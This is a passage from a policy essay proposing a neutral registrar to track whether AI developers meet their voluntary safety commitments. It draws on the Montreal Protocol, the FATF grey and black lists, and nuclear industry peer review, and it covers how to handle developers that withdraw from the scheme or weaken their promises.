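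The US nuclear industry has linked peer review to insurance. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates their plants. Their mutual insurer uses the ratings when it sets premiums. The institute can also embarrass managers in front of their directors. In early 1988 it sent a scathing assessment of the Peach Bottom plant to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut the plant in 1987, after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty, so this is weak evidence of what peers can do without a regulator.

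AI insurers have little claims history to help them price a missed evaluation. They may prefer to avoid the risk, and in late 2025 several large US insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. The richest developers can also pay for many losses themselves.

Investors are usually slow to change a company's behaviour. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li examined 2,152 attempts by a large asset manager to influence US companies on environmental, social and governance matters between 1999 and 2009. About 18% succeeded, taking a year and a half on average. A frontier developer could release several models in that time. Founders or a parent company may also control enough votes to ignore other shareholders.

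### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has managed most breaches without a court. A country that expects to miss a target can report itself, and another country or the treaty's secretariat can raise a concern. When the secretariat sees a possible breach in a country's data, it asks the country for an explanation, normally within three months. An unresolved case goes to a committee of ten countries.

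The committee looks for an "amicable solution", usually a plan that caps the country's use of the chemical each year. A country using 100 tonnes might agree to cut to 70 tonnes next year, 30 the year after and then zero. All the treaty's members vote on the committee's recommendations when they meet. The members can offer technical or financial help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty. When they issue a caution, they often warn that exporters may stop supplying the chemical if the country doesn't keep to its plan.

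The procedure had its first serious test in 1995, when Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine warned that they could not meet the January 1996 deadline for ending the use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals. All five eventually phased them out, but Russia did not stop production until December 2000, almost five years late. By then, foreign donors had helped pay to close its factories and the other members had limited its exports, so the Russian case does not show what friendly dialogue would have achieved alone.

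The procedure depends on honest data. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell quickly after the discovery became public and Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. Scientists could detect the unreported emissions with instruments in other countries, but no equivalent instrument can detect a skipped safety test from outside the company.

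### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The standards are not a treaty, and FATF cannot fine a country, so it publishes two lists instead. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under closer monitoring. The "black list" names countries whose weaknesses are so serious that FATF asks other countries to take protective measures.

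A country with a poor evaluation normally gets a year to improve before FATF decides whether to list it. If the country goes on the grey list, its government commits to an action plan with a deadline for each item. FATF reviews progress up to three times a year and publishes what remains to be done. When the country has finished, assessors visit to check that the reforms are in place and likely to last.

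Most countries complete their plans. By October 2018 FATF had publicly identified 68 countries, and 55 of them had made the necessary reforms and left the process. The time needed varies. Malta spent 12 months on the grey list, the United Arab Emirates 23, South Africa 32 and Pakistan 52. The deadlines in Pakistan's first plan had all expired by late 2019, but FATF kept giving it more time. FATF was stricter with Myanmar, moving it to the black list in October 2022, a year after its plan had expired.

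A listing costs a country money because banks act on it. They ask more questions about payments to and from the country, and some stop doing business there. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average, though some of that could reflect other problems in the listed countries. FATF's public list works partly because banks' own regulators can punish them for careless dealings with a risky country.

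### Why companies are harder to hold

FATF and the ozone treaty apply common rules that no member can rewrite alone, while each AI developer writes its own promises. Leaving is also harder for a country than for a developer, because FATF can list non-members and the ozone treaty restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. A developer can drop a voluntary commitment and keep selling the same product to the same customers.

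Assistance is also less useful for AI developers. Russia needed money to close factories, but a leading developer usually has the money and expertise to run a missing test. It may lack time, or may not want to know the result. An overseer could still help smaller developers by giving them access to testers or a standard set of evaluations.

The slowness of the two regimes would be a serious problem for AI. At the recent pace of releases, a model would have at least three successors before even Malta's 12 months ran out. An AI scheme can copy the dated plans and public lists, but its deadlines need to be set in days.

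### A minimal voluntary scheme

A small scheme could start with a neutral registrar that records promises and checks whether developers meet them on time. The Midas Project already does some of this. Its Watchtower dashboard tracks policy changes and alleged violations, according to Gallagher. But the group also campaigns and files complaints, so a developer can dismiss it as an opponent. Buyers, insurers and foundations could fund a separate registrar that takes no money from the developers it covers.

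Each entry would give the promise in the developer's own words, a due date and the evidence that would show completion. A safety report would be due on the day of the release. The developer would also agree to let the registrar publish the facts of a missed deadline, which would protect a small organisation from an expensive lawsuit.

When a deadline passes, the registrar would send a private notice giving the developer 14 days to deliver the work, correct a factual mistake or explain why it needs longer. After that, the registrar would publish the promise, the due date and the developer's reply, leaving out any detail that would help an attacker. Late delivery would change the status to "completed", but the entry would still show how many days late the work was. The entry would stay visible for three years after completion, to match the look-back period suggested earlier.

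The table applies these rules to the cases described earlier, as if the companies had registered the same promises and due dates and the registrar had sent each private notice on the due date.

| Case | Public notice | What the record would show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late evaluations | None | Completed 3 days late |
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 April 2025 | Short report 22 days late, after 8 days of public notice |
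| OpenAI's report on GPT-4.1 | 28 April 2025 | Disputed, with OpenAI's argument that it owed no report |
| xAI's updated framework | 24 May 2025 | Completed 102 days late, after 88 days of public notice |
| Six missing Seoul frameworks | 24 February 2025 | Still missing in December 2025 |

The registrar would have spared Anthropic a public notice over a trivial delay and made the six missing frameworks hard to overlook. It would have done less about Google's short report, because a registrar that checks only dates would mark a thin document as delivered. Developers should therefore also register a list of what each document will contain. The registrar could then record that the results of a promised test were missing without judging how good the test was.

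For long promises, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power, the registrar should ask for yearly milestones before it accepts the entry.

### A developer that withdraws

Suppose a developer receives a private notice about a skipped test and leaves the scheme on day 13, the day before the registrar is due to publish the notice. If the developer's page disappeared, leaving would be the easiest response to any serious notice. The registrar should keep the page, mark it "withdrew with one promise overdue" and still publish the notice on day 14. The developer would have agreed to this when it joined.

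That rule makes withdrawal visible but not necessarily expensive. In the earlier example, the untested model brought in about 15% of its developer's revenue. To offset that gain, customers who provide another 15% would have to leave, and the developer would still keep what it earned before they left. Losing a handful of worried buyers would not be enough, but losing a government that bought only from developers with no overdue promises might be, especially if other large customers adopted the same rule.

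A strict scheme could also discourage developers from joining, because a company that joined and delivered one report late would look worse than one that promised nothing. The registrar should therefore list every frontier developer, as FATF lists non-member countries, and show "no registered promises" beside those that stay out.

Some developers would not care. One that gives away its model weights has no sales contracts to lose, and one with a large consumer business may have users who never look at the register. If such a developer is also the most dangerous, the scheme can only warn people about it.

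### A developer that weakens its promises

A developer can avoid notices more quietly by changing a promise before it falls due. Such changes can be hard to judge. After its evaluations ran late, Anthropic extended the interval between them from three months to six, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That may well have been an improvement, but it also meant that the same delay would no longer count as a breach.

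The registrar can keep the old and new wording side by side, with the date of the change and the company's reason, without deciding which explanation is right. Anthropic already keeps such an archive for its roadmap, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which preserves the original text of a February 2026 goal to build a better internal method for finding ways around its safeguards. The target was 1 January 2027, and the company marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal, so a registrar would add an outside check of the evidence.

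A waiting period would make it less useful for a developer to change a commitment just before missing it. Any change that removed a commitment, postponed its date or added an exception would take effect only after 90 days, and anything due in the meantime would stay due. Improvements could apply immediately. Under this rule, Anthropic's decision of 24 February 2026 to drop its pause commitment would have taken effect on 25 May. The company could still have dropped it, but customers and staff would have had three months to object while the commitment still applied.

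The waiting period gives developers a reason to promise less from the start. They could also fill their pages with easy commitments and claim a perfect record. To prevent this, every page should have the same few headings, such as testing before release, publication of results and safeguards for internal use. The registrar would leave a heading blank if the developer has made no firm promise under it. A blank heading can never lead to a notice, so a customer who wants that test would have to write it into the contract.
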